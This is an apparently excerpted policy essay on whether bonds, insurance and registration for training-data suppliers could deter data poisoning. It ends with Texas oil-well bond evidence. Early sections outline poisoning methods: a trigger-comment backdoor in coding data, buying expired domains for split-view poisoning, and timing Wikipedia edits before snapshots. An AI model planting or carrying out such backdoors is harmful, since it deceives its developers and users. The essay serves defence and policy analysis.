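# Bonds, insurance and registration for training data suppliers as a defence against poisoned data

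## Poisoned training data, the firms that supply data, and the three duties

Training data is the material an AI model learns from, such as web pages, books, code, captioned photographs, and answers that people have written or graded. Few developers produce all of it themselves. Most license some, pay other firms to write or label some, and download a great deal for free. This material may already have passed through several organisations the developer has never dealt with, and if one of them passes on tampered data, the developer may train on it without noticing. One possible response is to require suppliers to register with a public authority, post a bond or carry insurance, which would give them a reason to check what they supply. Mining, oil and waste disposal have had such duties for decades, but for training data they are still only an idea.

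Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The crude form makes the model worse, for example by mislabelling a batch of images. A backdoor, which is harder to catch, is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, an attacker might add a few samples to a set of programming data in which insecure code always follows a particular comment. A coding model trained on that set would write secure code in testing, because testers have no reason to type the comment, but insecure code for anyone who does. The attacker needs little material. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to compromise every size of model tried.

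Ordinary computer security does little about poisoned data. In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, Sherman (2025) examines seven data components of AI systems, from training data to the software through which users reach a model, and identifies which existing safeguards work for each. Many do, including encryption and access controls, which protect a training set from thieves as they would any other file. But he singles out poisoning and backdoors as exceptions. Such controls catch changes that someone makes after the developer has collected the data. They don't help if the data was bad before it arrived, so the responsibility for preventing that falls mainly on whoever handled it earlier.

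Some writers use the word poisoning more loosely. The British law firm Penningtons, in *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, also counts accidental corruption, and its lawyers are right that accidents can cause harm too. They cite an experiment in which Betley, Tan, Warncke and others trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code that were not marked as insecure. The resulting model gave unsafe answers to questions unrelated to programming. A supplier could ship code like that by mistake. But only the narrower meaning, which requires an attacker, is workable in a duty, because almost every large dataset contains errors and a supplier bonded against mere inaccuracy would be in default from the first day.

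### Careless, deceived and malicious suppliers

A malicious supplier plants poisoned data itself. A careless supplier guards its systems or checks its sources so poorly that someone else can plant it. A deceived supplier takes sensible care but still passes on poisoned data, because someone tampered with it earlier in the supply chain and left no noticeable trace.

Sherman gives examples close to the malicious, careless and deceived supplier. Researchers might upload a doctored dataset to compromise the people who use it. A service provider might send code to hundreds of customers without requiring its own employees to use multifactor authentication. A volunteer group might unknowingly scrape inaccurate websites to build a training set for a chatbot that handles security questions. He classes the volunteers under poor security practice, though his later checklist rightly lists the accidental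 sourcing of poisoned data separately. The threat of a financial loss mainly affects careless suppliers, who could have spent more on checking and did not. A deceived supplier has no further check to buy and will put the loss down to bad luck, or leave the trade. A malicious one may have planned for the loss from the start, especially if it is a shell company whose owners are willing to forfeit a deposit.

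The files look the same in all three cases. Only the supplier's conduct separates them, and judging that conduct requires an agreed standard of care, which this trade does not yet have. For example, whether Sherman's volunteers count as careless or deceived depends on what checks one thinks they had a duty to make.

The attacker doesn't have to be a supplier, either. TechRadar's article *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to spoil the material those models learn from. If people like these put doctored pages on the open web, they deceive every firm that collects the pages.

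### Who supplies the data

A data supplier is anyone who provides training data to a model developer, paid or unpaid. These suppliers work in trades that have little in common.

A licensor, such as a publisher, controls material and lets developers use it for a fee. A data broker gathers datasets, often from proprietary sources, and sells them directly or through a marketplace. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that the leading AI labs have not explicitly confirmed buying from brokers, though there are several allegations and some preliminary evidence that they do. Without that confirmation, the trade is awkward to regulate. The survey predicts that the trade will grow as developers run out of fresh public data.

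Labelling firms mainly sell work on data. Their staff or freelancers tag images, write sample answers and rank a model's replies. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins and colleagues, 2025) classes Scale and Amazon's Turk platform as data services, along with firms that generate synthetic data. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) adds Mercor. The weak point is the people who do the work, and one of Sherman's worries is that a developer might hire freelance labellers with a history of illicit hacking.

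Curators of web-scale datasets such as LAION-2B and COYO-700M mainly publish lists of web addresses for captioned images. Each developer downloads the images itself, perhaps years after the curator looked at them. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys one controls what the next developer downloads from it. This technique is known as split-view poisoning, and it can work even if the curator did nothing wrong on the day of publication. Enough domains for an effective attack cost roughly $1,000, and as little as $60 for COYO-700M, according to joint guidance from US, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published.

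Developers can also get data from free repositories. The non-profit Common Crawl has archived more than 250 billion web pages since 2007 and makes them available to anyone. Amazon Web Services, Kaggle and GitHub host datasets that other people upload, and universities publish the data behind their studies. Wikipedia releases a snapshot of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can edit pages shortly beforehand and have the edits copied before a volunteer reverts them. According to an analysis the agencies cite, such edits could poison up to 6.5 per cent of the encyclopaedia. None of these bodies earns anything from the developer, and often their only contract with the developer is a licence.

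Several parties may handle a single item of data. In *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, Sheh and Geappen (2025) sort these parties into creators, hosts, aggregators and users. For a picture in a web-scale list, the creator is the photographer, the host is the site where the photographer posted it, the aggregator is the curator who listed its address, and the user is the developer. One company can fill all four roles for an in-house dataset, but with web data the parties are usually strangers to one another, and a host may not know that its files are in a training set.

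Sheh and Geappen compare this with processed food. A batch number lets a manufacturer trace a contaminated ingredient to its source and warn the supplier, who can then warn everyone else who bought from the same batch. Equivalent practice for AI is still being developed, and many models and applications can depend on one dataset. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a study of licences, linked 3,198 datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models, to 6,218 models and 26,302 applications. It counted 294,012 possible chains from dataset to model to application before filtering, or about ninety per dataset. Each chain records a declared dependence and doesn't prove that a backdoor would carry through from the dataset to the application, but the count gives some idea of how many parties might have a grievance against one bad supplier.

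Private deals are harder to follow. Cen and colleagues started with 36 large model developers and used automated searches to map about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. The map omits unannounced deals, and a regulator listing data suppliers from public records would miss them too. Cen and colleagues also observe that responsibility fragments when many organisations build a system together.

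To guard against poisoned data, Sherman advises AI developers to check their suppliers much as banks and exporters check their customers, an approach he calls "Know Your Supplier". A developer would find out who owns the supplier, where it is incorporated, and whether there are signs of a criminal front or a foreign government's influence. It can also write security terms into every contract, commission independent audits, put new suppliers through a trial period, review them each quarter, and require them to attest to the steps they take against poisoning. If the data comes from a free university repository, the developer should find out whether the university made the datasets or only hosts them for others, and whether outsiders can upload whatever they like.

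This advice is sensible, but Sherman concedes that its main weakness is how opaque much of the chain is. Companies do not readily disclose their sources, and the chain of custody is unclear for many files on free sites. Each buyer must also do its own checking, and a buyer that finds a problem can do little except walk away or sue. Penningtons recommends data integrity warranties, audit rights, deadlines for reporting incidents and an explicit allocation of liability, and a large developer can probably get these terms from a supplier that wants its business. But a warranty from a firm with no money is worth very little, and a developer that downloaded the data for free usually has no warranty at all.

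### Registration, bonds and insurance

Registration is meant to make a supplier easy to find. The firm gives a public authority its name and address, perhaps also its owners and line of business, and keeps the entry current. A buyer who has traced a bad file then knows whom to pursue, and a regulator knows where to send an inspector. Registration does not set aside any money for damages. *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (Boyd, 2001), a review of American environmental rules, gives government figures on underground petroleum tanks that illustrate both the use and the limits of a register. Of an estimated 190,000 abandoned tanks, 152,000 had never been registered, and their owners were often difficult to locate. The other 38,000 had been abandoned even though they were registered.

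The other two duties are forms of financial assurance, which are rules that require a firm to show that money will be available to meet a future obligation.

A surety bond is a promise by a third party, the surety, to pay up to a fixed sum if the bonded firm fails in its duty. The surety is usually an insurance company. The bonded firm, called the principal, would here be the data supplier. The party entitled to payment is the beneficiary. In environmental law this is the government, though a data bond could name the developers who bought the data. The supplier pays the surety a fee, typically a simple percentage of the bond's face value. If the supplier fails in its duty and does not remedy the failure, the beneficiary claims on the bond and the surety pays. The surety then seeks repayment from the supplier. It normally has a written right to do so, and Boyd notes that the common law would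 favour its claim even without one. The supplier therefore bears the loss as far as it is able to pay. The surety's real risk is that the supplier becomes insolvent, and its fee mainly reflects that risk.

An insurer collects premiums from many clients and pays the claims against the few who cause harm, whether or not they are solvent. It does not ordinarily ask them for the money back. It therefore has to consider how accident-prone each client is. Boyd finds that insurers vary their prices with the client's risks much more than sureties do.

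Some invented figures make the difference plainer. Suppose poisoned data costs a developer $500,000, and the supplier is legally answerable for all of it. The supplier may have a $1 million bond, or a $1 million policy under which it bears the first $50,000 of any claim, or neither. Leaving fees, premiums and legal costs aside, the loss falls like this:

| Security | If the supplier is solvent | If the supplier has $100,000 left |
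|---|---|---|
| None | Supplier $500,000 | Supplier $100,000, developer $400,000 |
| Surety bond | Supplier $500,000 | Supplier $100,000, surety $400,000 |
| Insurance | Supplier $50,000, insurer $450,000 | Supplier $50,000, insurer $450,000 |

The bond protects the developer when the supplier cannot pay, and a solvent supplier still bears as much of the loss as it would without one. Insurance also protects the developer, but it shifts most of the loss from the supplier to the insurer. The supplier's incentive to take care then depends on whether the insurer inspects its clients or charges careless ones more.

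Boyd argues that bonds fit obligations known in advance, while insurance fits uncertain harms. A landfill operator knows that it will have to cap and replant the site, and typically bonds that work. It does not know whether the groundwater will become contaminated, so it insures against that. A data supplier is in both positions. It is uncertain whether a dataset will turn out to contain poison and how much damage will follow, but not whether the supplier carried out a listed set of checks. A bond therefore suits a duty to check better than a promise of clean data. Boyd warns against treating the distinction as too sharp, and insurance companies often sell both products.

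Compulsory insurance also gives insurers a say in who may trade. Nearly all major oil terminals require tankers to carry liability cover. When tankers carrying Iranian oil lost access to insurance, they could not unload, and Iran's exports plummeted, as the Washington think tank CSIS recounts in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. A data supplier that no insurer would cover could be shut out of the market in the same way, even if nothing was wrong with its data.

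### What governments ask for now

In May 2025, six security agencies, including the US National Security Agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, issued joint guidance that is the closest thing to an official demand on data suppliers. They recommend technical measures such as digital signatures and advise anyone who uses third-party data to "strongly consider requiring a formal certification" from the provider that its systems are free from known compromised data. They also say curators should be able to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it.

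All of this is voluntary, and the certificate covers only known compromises, so a supplier that has never checked its data can truthfully sign one. The agencies set no penalty for a false certificate and provide no fund to pay a buyer who relied on one. They say they do not go further on method because filtering bad data at web scale is still an area of active research, and they call it "a best-effort endeavor". Pages crawled straight from the web have no trusted curator who could certify them. The agencies advise organisations that cannot do their own checking not to use such data until some kind of trust infrastructure exists.

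No known law or bill in any country requires training data suppliers to carry a bond or insurance, though a clause in a long bill could easily have escaped notice. Legislators have chosen disclosure and registration instead. The EU's AI Act, as Penningtons summarises it, requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their sources of training data. California now requires data brokers to disclose whether they have shared or sold a consumer's data to a developer of generative AI, according to MultiState's *AI Training Data Disclosure Requirements Gain Momentum Nationwide*. Another California bill, AB 3204, proposed yearly registration and a fee for "data digesters", which MultiState's *Data Digesters Beware* describes as businesses that train AI on personal information. The duty would therefore have fallen on the users of data, not its suppliers. A data broker bill in the New York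 State Senate has headings for registration, a security programme and civil penalties, but none for a bond or insurance. The American measures mainly protect the privacy of the people the data describes, so a broker could comply with registration and disclosure rules and still supply poisoned data.

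## Working out whether a bond would change what a supplier does

A buyer can already sue a supplier for losses caused by its poisoned data, at least if a contract or the general law makes the supplier liable. If the threat of a lawsuit made suppliers careful enough, a bond would only add cost. The main reason to doubt that the threat is enough is that many suppliers could not pay the damages.

### Firms that cannot pay

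Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident costing $100,000. That person would lose the same $30,000 whether the damage came to $30,000 or $100,000, so they have no financial reason to prevent the other $70,000 of harm. They will tend to take too little care, and they may take up a risky activity they would have avoided if they had to pay for all the harm. They may well decide against insurance too, because seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses they would never have had to cover themselves.

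Firms can also arrange to have little to lose, and Boyd describes how polluters do it. Bankruptcy law shields them from creditors, and environmental claims generally get no priority over other debts. A firm that sells its whole business usually passes its liabilities to the purchaser, but one that sells its assets piecemeal, or retires them over the years, can leave nobody able to pay a claim. Boyd cites research by Ringleb and Wiggins that attributes a 20 per cent rise in the number of small American corporations between 1967 and 1980 to the wish to avoid liability. Many firms couldn't meet their obligations even without such planning. In a government study of 40 medium-sized waste disposal firms, 37 had estimated obligations larger than their net worth.

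Many data suppliers are probably firms like these. A labelling firm or a small broker owns little that a creditor could seize, and a backdoor can stay hidden for years. By the time someone finds it, the owners may have taken out the profits and closed the company.

A firm can escape liability because it has too little money to pay, or because nobody traces the harm to it, however wealthy it is. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that earlier writers conflated these two problems, and they propose treating them separately. The distinction matters for bonds because a bond makes money available for compensation but doesn't help identify who should pay it.

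### The supplier's choice

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, models someone who chooses a level of care x at a cost of x. Care lowers the probability of harm, p(x). If harm of size h occurs, the person pays h or all their assets, y, whichever is less. They choose x to minimise x + p(x) × min(y, h), but the socially best level of care minimises x + p(x) × h.

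To simplify, suppose a data supplier either makes or skips a single check, which costs c and lowers the probability of harm by d. Let H be the harm and q the traceability, meaning the probability that someone notices the harm and proves that it came from this supplier. The supplier has assets A, and its owners have deposited a separate cash bond B.

If someone traces harm to the supplier, it loses min(A + B, H). Suppose the probability of harm is p₀ without the check and p₁ with it, so that d = p₀ − p₁. A supplier that skips the check expects to lose p₀ × q × min(A + B, H). A supplier that makes it expects to lose c + p₁ × q × min(A + B, H). The check therefore pays for the supplier only if

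c < d × q × min(A + B, H)

The check is worthwhile for society if c < d × H. The two conditions are the same for a supplier that is certain to be traced and rich enough to pay. Any other supplier will skip some checks that it ought to make.

A check can be worth far more to society than to the supplier that pays for it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a check costs $40,000 a year and lowers the yearly probability of a $20 million loss by two percentage points. It is worth $400,000 a year to society, or ten times its cost. But a supplier with assets of $500,000 can lose no more than that, even if the loss is certain to be traced to it. The check therefore saves the supplier only 2 per cent of $500,000, or $10,000 a year, so the supplier skips it.

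To make the check pay, the supplier must stand to lose more than c ÷ (d × q), which is $2 million divided by q. It already has $500,000 at stake, and the bond must supply the rest:

| Traceability (q) | Amount the supplier must stand to lose | Cash bond needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | $1.5 million |
| 0.5 | $4 million | $3.5 million |
| 0.2 | $10 million | $9.5 million |
| 0.1 | $20 million | $19.5 million |
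| 0.05 | $40 million | No bond up to the full harm is enough |

These are break-even points, so the bond would have to be slightly larger in practice. A $1.5 million bond is a lot for a firm worth $500,000 but perhaps feasible, while a $9.5 million bond is almost certainly out of the question. If the bond pays out only for harm done, it cannot work when traceability is below 0.1, because deterring the supplier would take a potential loss larger than the harm.

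The cut-off of 0.1 is the cost of the check divided by its value to society, c ÷ (d × H), so it is much easier to get suppliers to run checks that are cheap and effective. If the same check cost $4,000, the supplier would need only $200,000 at stake when q is 1, and it already has that much. When q is 0.2, it would need $1 million at stake, and so would have to post a bond of $500,000. A legislator who wants bonds to work should start with cheap, effective checks and leave expensive ones until tracing improves.

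The size of d may be the hardest thing to know. The calculation assumes that the supplier can estimate how much safer a check makes its data, but a supplier that has never looked for poison has little evidence for that estimate. Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, argues that firms have only a weak private incentive to uncover the harm that activities with no historical precedent might do. A supplier that wrongly believes its check is useless will skip it even with a large bond at stake.

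### Refinements to the calculation

A firm that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on the check anyway, so care costs a judgment-proof firm slightly less than the formula implies. Shavell notes this effect but sets it aside because it matters less when harm is unlikely. The effect is tiny here. If the check lowers the probability of harm from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, its effective cost to a supplier certain to be traced falls from $40,000 to $39,600.

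Lost business matters more. A supplier caught selling poisoned data would probably lose customers as well as its assets, so one with future profits worth $1.5 million may check its data carefully even without a bond. The formula therefore understates the care an established firm takes. It is more accurate for a new firm or one that plans to close.

The bond needed also depends on whether the supplier must pay for all harm from its data (strict liability) or only for harm that follows from skipping a required check (a fault-based rule). Shavell shows that a fault-based rule gives firms a stronger incentive to take care, because a supplier that does the check owes nothing, whereas under strict liability the check only lowers its chance of having to pay. So p₀, the probability of harm without the check, replaces d in the formula. If p₀ is 3 per cent and harm is certain to be traced to the supplier,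 the supplier needs $1.33 million at stake instead of $2 million, and the bond falls from $1.5 million to about $830,000. This is another reason to attach a bond to a duty to check, though the advantage depends on courts being able to tell whether the supplier met that duty.

A regulator could also take part of the bond whenever an inspector finds that the supplier skipped the check, whether or not any harm followed. The supplier's expected loss would then depend on the chance of an inspection, rather than the chance that harm occurs and is traced to the supplier. If inspectors visit one supplier in ten each year and always recognise a skipped check, a penalty of just over $400,000 would make skipping the check more expensive, on average, than spending $40,000 to do it. The example supplier could pay that penalty from its own assets, so the bond would mainly protect against those assets disappearing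 before the regulator could collect.

Ben-Shahar (2018), in *Data Pollution*, suggests a different way round the tracing problem. He writes about the collection and leaking of personal data, which he compares to industrial pollution. Victims of a leak rarely win damages because they cannot show which leak led to the misuse of their details. He would have the state charge the firm that leaked the data for the expected harm, without having to find individual victims. An identity theft costs its victim about $1,500 on average, and he puts the chance of one after a leak of social security numbers at perhaps 14 to 30 per cent. A firm would then owe $210 to $450 for each person exposed, or at least $210 million for a million people. He would also require firms to carry insurance so that they could pay.

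The same approach would partly help with poisoned data. A regulator that found a planted backdoor in a supplier's files could charge the supplier for it without waiting for an accident or proving harm. But the regulator would still have to find the backdoor, and it would have no good basis for setting the amount. Surveys can measure the average loss from identity theft because millions of people have suffered it, but nobody has a comparable average for poisoned documents.

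### Finding the money for a bond

Bonds have practical limits even if the calculations support using them. In *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991) drew on research about deposits that workers give their employers and forfeit if they shirk. They identified three limits that carry over to environmental bonds: moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions. Their motivating example was polluted runoff from farmland, which is hard to trace to a particular farm. Web data is similarly hard to trace to its source.

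A firm with a liquidity constraint cannot raise the money for a bond, however good its business. Even if a firm can, locking the money up has a cost. Suppose cash in a locked account earns five percentage points a year less than the owners could earn elsewhere. A $1.5 million bond then costs them $75,000 a year, and a $9.5 million bond costs $475,000, which is more than the check's net benefit of $360,000. Much of the $475,000 is not a loss to society, because the bank can lend the deposit to someone else, but the supplier must recover it from customers or leave the business. One deposit could cover several datasets and checks, which would spread the cost.

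The money also has to come from the owners. If the supplier deposits $500,000 that it already had, A falls by as much as B rises and nothing changes. If it deposits $1.5 million from a loan that only the business is liable for and then forfeits the deposit, the lender bears the loss unless the firm can repay, and the owners lose no more than before. A regulator can't tell from the account balance alone where the money came from.

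A bond requirement may be partly intended to shut out suppliers with few assets. Shavell points out that those with the fewest assets would take the least care and are also the most likely to enter a trade in which they do more harm than good. In his model, however, the best minimum-asset requirement is always set below the full harm, because a stricter one also excludes useful firms. His earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are about $100,000. Requiring assets of $2 million would exclude some operators who would willingly have paid the $100,000.

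The data supplier presents the same dilemma. If it posts a $1.5 million bond and any harm is certain to be traced to it, it makes the check, and the probability of harm falls to 1 per cent. It then expects to pay $20,000 a year, but the harm averages $200,000 a year, so it may stay in business when it ought to leave. A bond for the full $20 million would solve this problem, but few small suppliers could post one.

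Moral hazard can also affect the party that collects the bond. A developer whose model misbehaves for some other reason would gain by blaming a bonded supplier. If false claims succeed about as often against careful suppliers as against careless ones, they make the trade more expensive without giving anyone a reason to check. Legal restrictions may also make it hard to set a penalty larger than the harm, which is the obvious way to compensate for low traceability. With q at 0.05, the example supplier would have to forfeit $40 million for a $20 million loss. Common-law courts often refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is far out of proportion to the interest it protects, so such a penalty would probably need a statute.

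Shogren and his co-authors also considered schemes that employers use instead of deposits, including wages above the market rate and pay that rises with length of service. A data buyer could similarly pay a trusted supplier more than the going price, so that the supplier has a valuable contract to lose, or hold back part of each payment for a few years. Unlike a bond, either would give a supplier with no savings something to lose.

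### Why a surety bond works differently from cash

Most firms that need a bond would rather buy one from a surety than set aside cash. The surety has a right to repayment from the supplier for any claim it pays, so the supplier still bears the loss, but only up to the amount it can repay.

Suppose the example supplier gets its $1.5 million bond from a surety, tracing is again certain, and poisoned data causes a $20 million loss. The surety pays the buyers $1.5 million and then seeks repayment from the supplier, which has only $500,000. The supplier loses that $500,000, as it would have without the bond, so the check is still worth only $10,000 to it. The bond may even slightly weaken the supplier's incentive to run the check. If the surety charges 3 per cent, or $45,000, the supplier has $455,000 left to lose and the check is worth $9,100. Shavell describes the same effect for insurance premiums.

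A surety bond can therefore make this supplier more careful only through what the surety does before issuing or renewing the bond. The surety would lose $1 million on a claim if it recovered everything the supplier had, or the full $1.5 million if other creditors took the supplier's assets first. The check lowers the probability of that loss by two percentage points, saving the surety an average of $20,000 to $30,000 a year. This gives the surety a reason to get the supplier to make the check, which it could do through price, screening or collateral.

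A lower fee for careful suppliers is probably the weakest of these. Even if the surety passed on its whole saving, the supplier would gain only $30,000 to $40,000 from the check, including its own $10,000 or so, which is not quite enough to cover the cost. A bond of about $2 million would raise the gain enough, but only if the surety could tell whether the supplier had made the check and adjusted its fee accordingly. Sureties don't usually set their fees this way.

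Screening could do more if suppliers cannot trade without a bond, because a surety could then force a supplier to close by refusing it one. A firm that makes $200,000 a year would rather spend $40,000 on the check than close. But sureties would have to learn how to judge checks on data, and this surety would not spend more on learning than the $20,000 to $30,000 it would save.

If the surety asks for collateral, the owners again have their own money at stake. A supplier that deposits $1.5 million with the surety is in nearly the same position as one that has posted a cash bond, and has the same trouble finding the money. Boyd notes that before banks issue a letter of credit, which is a similar product, they may require collateral or a deposit depending on the customer's financial health. The firms with the least to lose are therefore the most likely to be asked for collateral, which they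 are also the least able to provide. In the formula, B should include only cash or collateral that the owners would lose, not the face value of a surety bond.

An insurer faces the same task, since its client bears even less of the loss. In Shavell's example, cutting the probability of an accident by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100 to someone with assets of $100,000. If that person holds $500,000 of cover and the insurer adjusts the premium to their care, the same improvement saves them $500. If the insurer cannot observe care, compulsory cover reduces it. In Shavell's 1986 model, people forced by law to buy full cover from such an insurer take no care at all.

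### A supplier that poisons data on purpose

Unlike the careless supplier considered so far, a deliberate poisoner wants the harm to happen and will weigh the bond against what the attack is worth. Suppose an attacker sets up a shell company whose only asset is a $1.5 million cash bond. If the chance of being traced before the deposit is returned is 0.2, the attacker expects to lose $300,000. An intelligence service, or a criminal group that expects to make several million dollars, could treat that as an ordinary expense. A surety bond would be cheaper still, because the shell would pay only the fee and any collateral and would have nothing left to repay the surety.

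The bond could even help the attacker, since buyers may trust a bonded supplier and examine its data less closely. This is a serious worry, but it is limited because the bond is small compared with the possible loss. In the example, a $1.5 million bond leaves at least $18 million of a $20 million loss uncovered, so a developer that would bear much of that still has good reason to test the data it buys. The authorities could also make clear that a bond shows only that some money is available.

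Most attackers have no need to become suppliers. They can edit a public page or buy an expired domain for little money, then wait for careless suppliers to collect the poisoned data. A bond that makes those suppliers check their sources also makes this attack harder, even though the attacker never posts a bond. Attackers who trade as suppliers under their own names may be rarer, though nobody has good figures on this.

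Criminal law is more likely to deter that poisoner. Shavell observes that fear of prison may influence people who would not take care if only their assets were at stake. But the police must be able to find and arrest the person. Registration helps if it records the real owners, and a surety that investigates its clients may notice that a new company has no history and no obvious source of funds. Neither helps much against someone who works for a foreign state and never leaves it.

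Compensating victims is a weak reason on its own to require a bond, because lawsuits are an expensive way to move money. Shavell's 2005 paper cites a survey of the American tort system in which victims received only 42 per cent of what defendants paid out. A developer worried about deliberate attacks might do better to insure itself.

### Leaving it to the buyers

Developers could deal with careless suppliers themselves by demanding warranties, paying for audits, testing samples and refusing to buy. Shavell's work provides considerable support for this objection. He finds that rules requiring firms to show assets or insurance tend to be undesirable when the people at risk are the firm's own customers, because customers consider the expected harm when deciding what to buy and a safer firm can charge them more. Model developers are customers of their data suppliers and are usually sophisticated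 buyers.

In the example, a developer that would bear the whole $20 million loss gains $400,000 from a check that costs $40,000, so it could pay for the check itself. The check is worth its cost to any buyer that would bear at least a tenth of the loss, or $2 million, even if the supplier is penniless. A buyer that also wants a bond can ask for one in the contract.

This works less well if most of the harm falls on other people. Suppose the developer would bear $1 million of the harm, and the businesses and members of the public who use its model would bear the other $19 million. The check is then worth $20,000 to the developer, so it will not pay $40,000 for it. Ben-Shahar makes the same argument about personal data. Buyers avoid kerosene heaters that give off fumes inside their own homes, but they give much less weight to pollution that harms strangers. He finds that contracts protect data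 well when the customer would suffer the harm, as with cloud storage.

A similar problem arises when many buyers use the same data. If twenty developers license one dataset and each would lose $1 million, the check is worth $400,000 to them together but only $20,000 to each, so each would prefer that another pay for it. They could split the cost, but competitors may not know who else has bought the data. A legal duty on the supplier avoids the need for the developers to agree.

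Buyers must also be able to tell whether a supplier is careful. Shavell's own argument depends on whether customers can observe the risk and the firm's assets. Ben-Shahar classes data security as a credence good, meaning that customers cannot easily judge its quality even after buying it. Data that may hide a backdoor is similar. But a public bond does not remove this difficulty, because a surety or a regulator would have to judge the same data, and a large AI developer may well be better at that than either.

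Another possibility is to make developers pay for the harm their models do to others, including harm from poisoned data. A developer would then bear most of the $20 million and have a strong reason to insist on the check. Shavell finds that such extended liability works well if the party made liable can observe how careful the other is. Boyd prefers financial assurance because business partners may also be insolvent, and because dividing liability among them can lead to costly disputes. Insolvency is a small concern with the largest developers, which are much richer than most of their suppliers, but a greater one with a start-up that trains a model on purchased data.

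If a rich developer buys from a single supplier and is liable for what its model does, a compulsory bond would add little to a good contract. There is a stronger case for requiring a bond when a supplier sells the same data to many developers, especially if outsiders would bear much of the harm and a cheap check would prevent it. Even then, someone has to be able to trace the poisoned data to the supplier. This comparison doesn't cover free data, because a developer that downloads it pays no price that could be raised. Free repositories would also find it hardest to fund a bond.

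## Checking the theory against oil wells in Texas and fuel tanks in Michigan

In 2002 Texas began to require a bond from every oil and gas operator, and in 1995 Michigan made the owners of underground fuel tanks buy private insurance. Both industries had many small firms that, like small data suppliers, could do more damage than they could pay for. Economists have measured what happened in both, so we can compare the theory with how firms behaved.

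### The Texas bond requirement

An operator is supposed to plug an oil well at the end of the well's life, sealing it so that oil, gas and brine can't escape. If the operator goes bankrupt or disappears first, the well becomes an orphan well and the state has to plug it. Texas had a partial bond requirement from 1991, and a law passed in June 2001 extended it to all operators. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses this change to measure how much the prospect of bankruptcy affects safety.

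Staggered licence renewals made it possible to compare bonded and unbonded firms. Every operator renews its licence once a year, in a month assigned by the Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator. From March 2002, no operator could renew without a bond. A firm due in March needed one immediately, while a firm due in February could go without until February 2003. For most of a year, bonded and unbonded firms worked in the same state at the same oil price. Firms could not choose their month, and Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports that the twelve monthly groups differed in size no more than chance would explain.

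The data are the commission's records on 10,489 operators. They include the monthly output of each lease (a tract with one or more wells), 3,404 orphan wells, and 11,101 violations of the rules on protecting water and plugging inactive wells. Many operators were tiny, with a fifth earning less than about $27,000 a year from oil and gas, in 2010 dollars.

In a normal year about one operator in ten left the industry. The requirement raised that by five to seven percentage points, and small firms accounted for most of the increase. The table shows the percentage of firms leaving in each year from March to February, among those already producing before 1997:

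| Operators by size | 2001 | 2002 (bond phased in) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Second fifth | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Third fifth | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

Fewer firms left in 2003 than in 2001, so the bond may have hastened some departures that were coming anyway.

The smallest 80 per cent of firms also cut their output by about 5 per cent when they became bonded. In the surrounding years, renewing a licence had no measurable effect on output. In the changeover year, 15.6 per cent of the leases held by the smallest three-fifths of firms changed hands, compared with 9 per cent in the years on either side. Among their high-quality leases, the rate more than tripled, from 3.9 to 12.8 per cent. Sales bunched in the renewal month and the two months before it, which suggests owners were selling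 to avoid the bond.

The environmental improvements were large. Before the requirement, operators leaving the industry orphaned about eight wells for every hundred leases they ran, and afterwards about two and a half. The statewide total fell from about 16 orphan wells a month to about 3. Boomhower estimates that one orphan well does roughly $120,000 of damage, mostly through the risk to groundwater, but warns that the figure depends on strong assumptions. If it is right, thirteen fewer wells a month would prevent about $19 million of damage a year. Violations fell by about 23 per cent. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well uncontrolled, fell by about 69 per cent relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

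The results on exit and output are the most reliable, because they make the best use of the staggered renewals. The environmental results mostly compare the years before and after, so something else that changed at the same time might explain them. Boomhower found that the commission's other new rules from 2001 and 2002 were mainly procedural. When he added neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the fall in the share of departing firms that orphaned wells barely changed, but the estimated fall in blowouts shrank from 66 to 51 per cent.

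He reports no Louisiana comparison for violations, and the records contain only the violations that the commission caught. But if the commission had just inspected less, recorded violations by large firms should have fallen too. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that they did not. It adds that premiums depended on a driller's ability to pay for damage and its safety record. A small driller with a better record could therefore expect a lower premium, which may explain why violations fell after the law passed in June 2001, months before anyone needed the new bond. This pricing also suggests that these sureties did more to assess their clients than sureties usually do.

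In the orphan-well figures, Boomhower counts a departing firm as bonded only if it left in March 2003 or later, so firms that quit during the changeover rather than post a bond are in the "before" group. Part of the improvement therefore came from bad operators leaving, and we can't tell from the figures how much the remaining firms changed their habits. A new bond requirement also gives no protection against a firm that walks away before its bond is due.

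### Why Texas still has orphan wells

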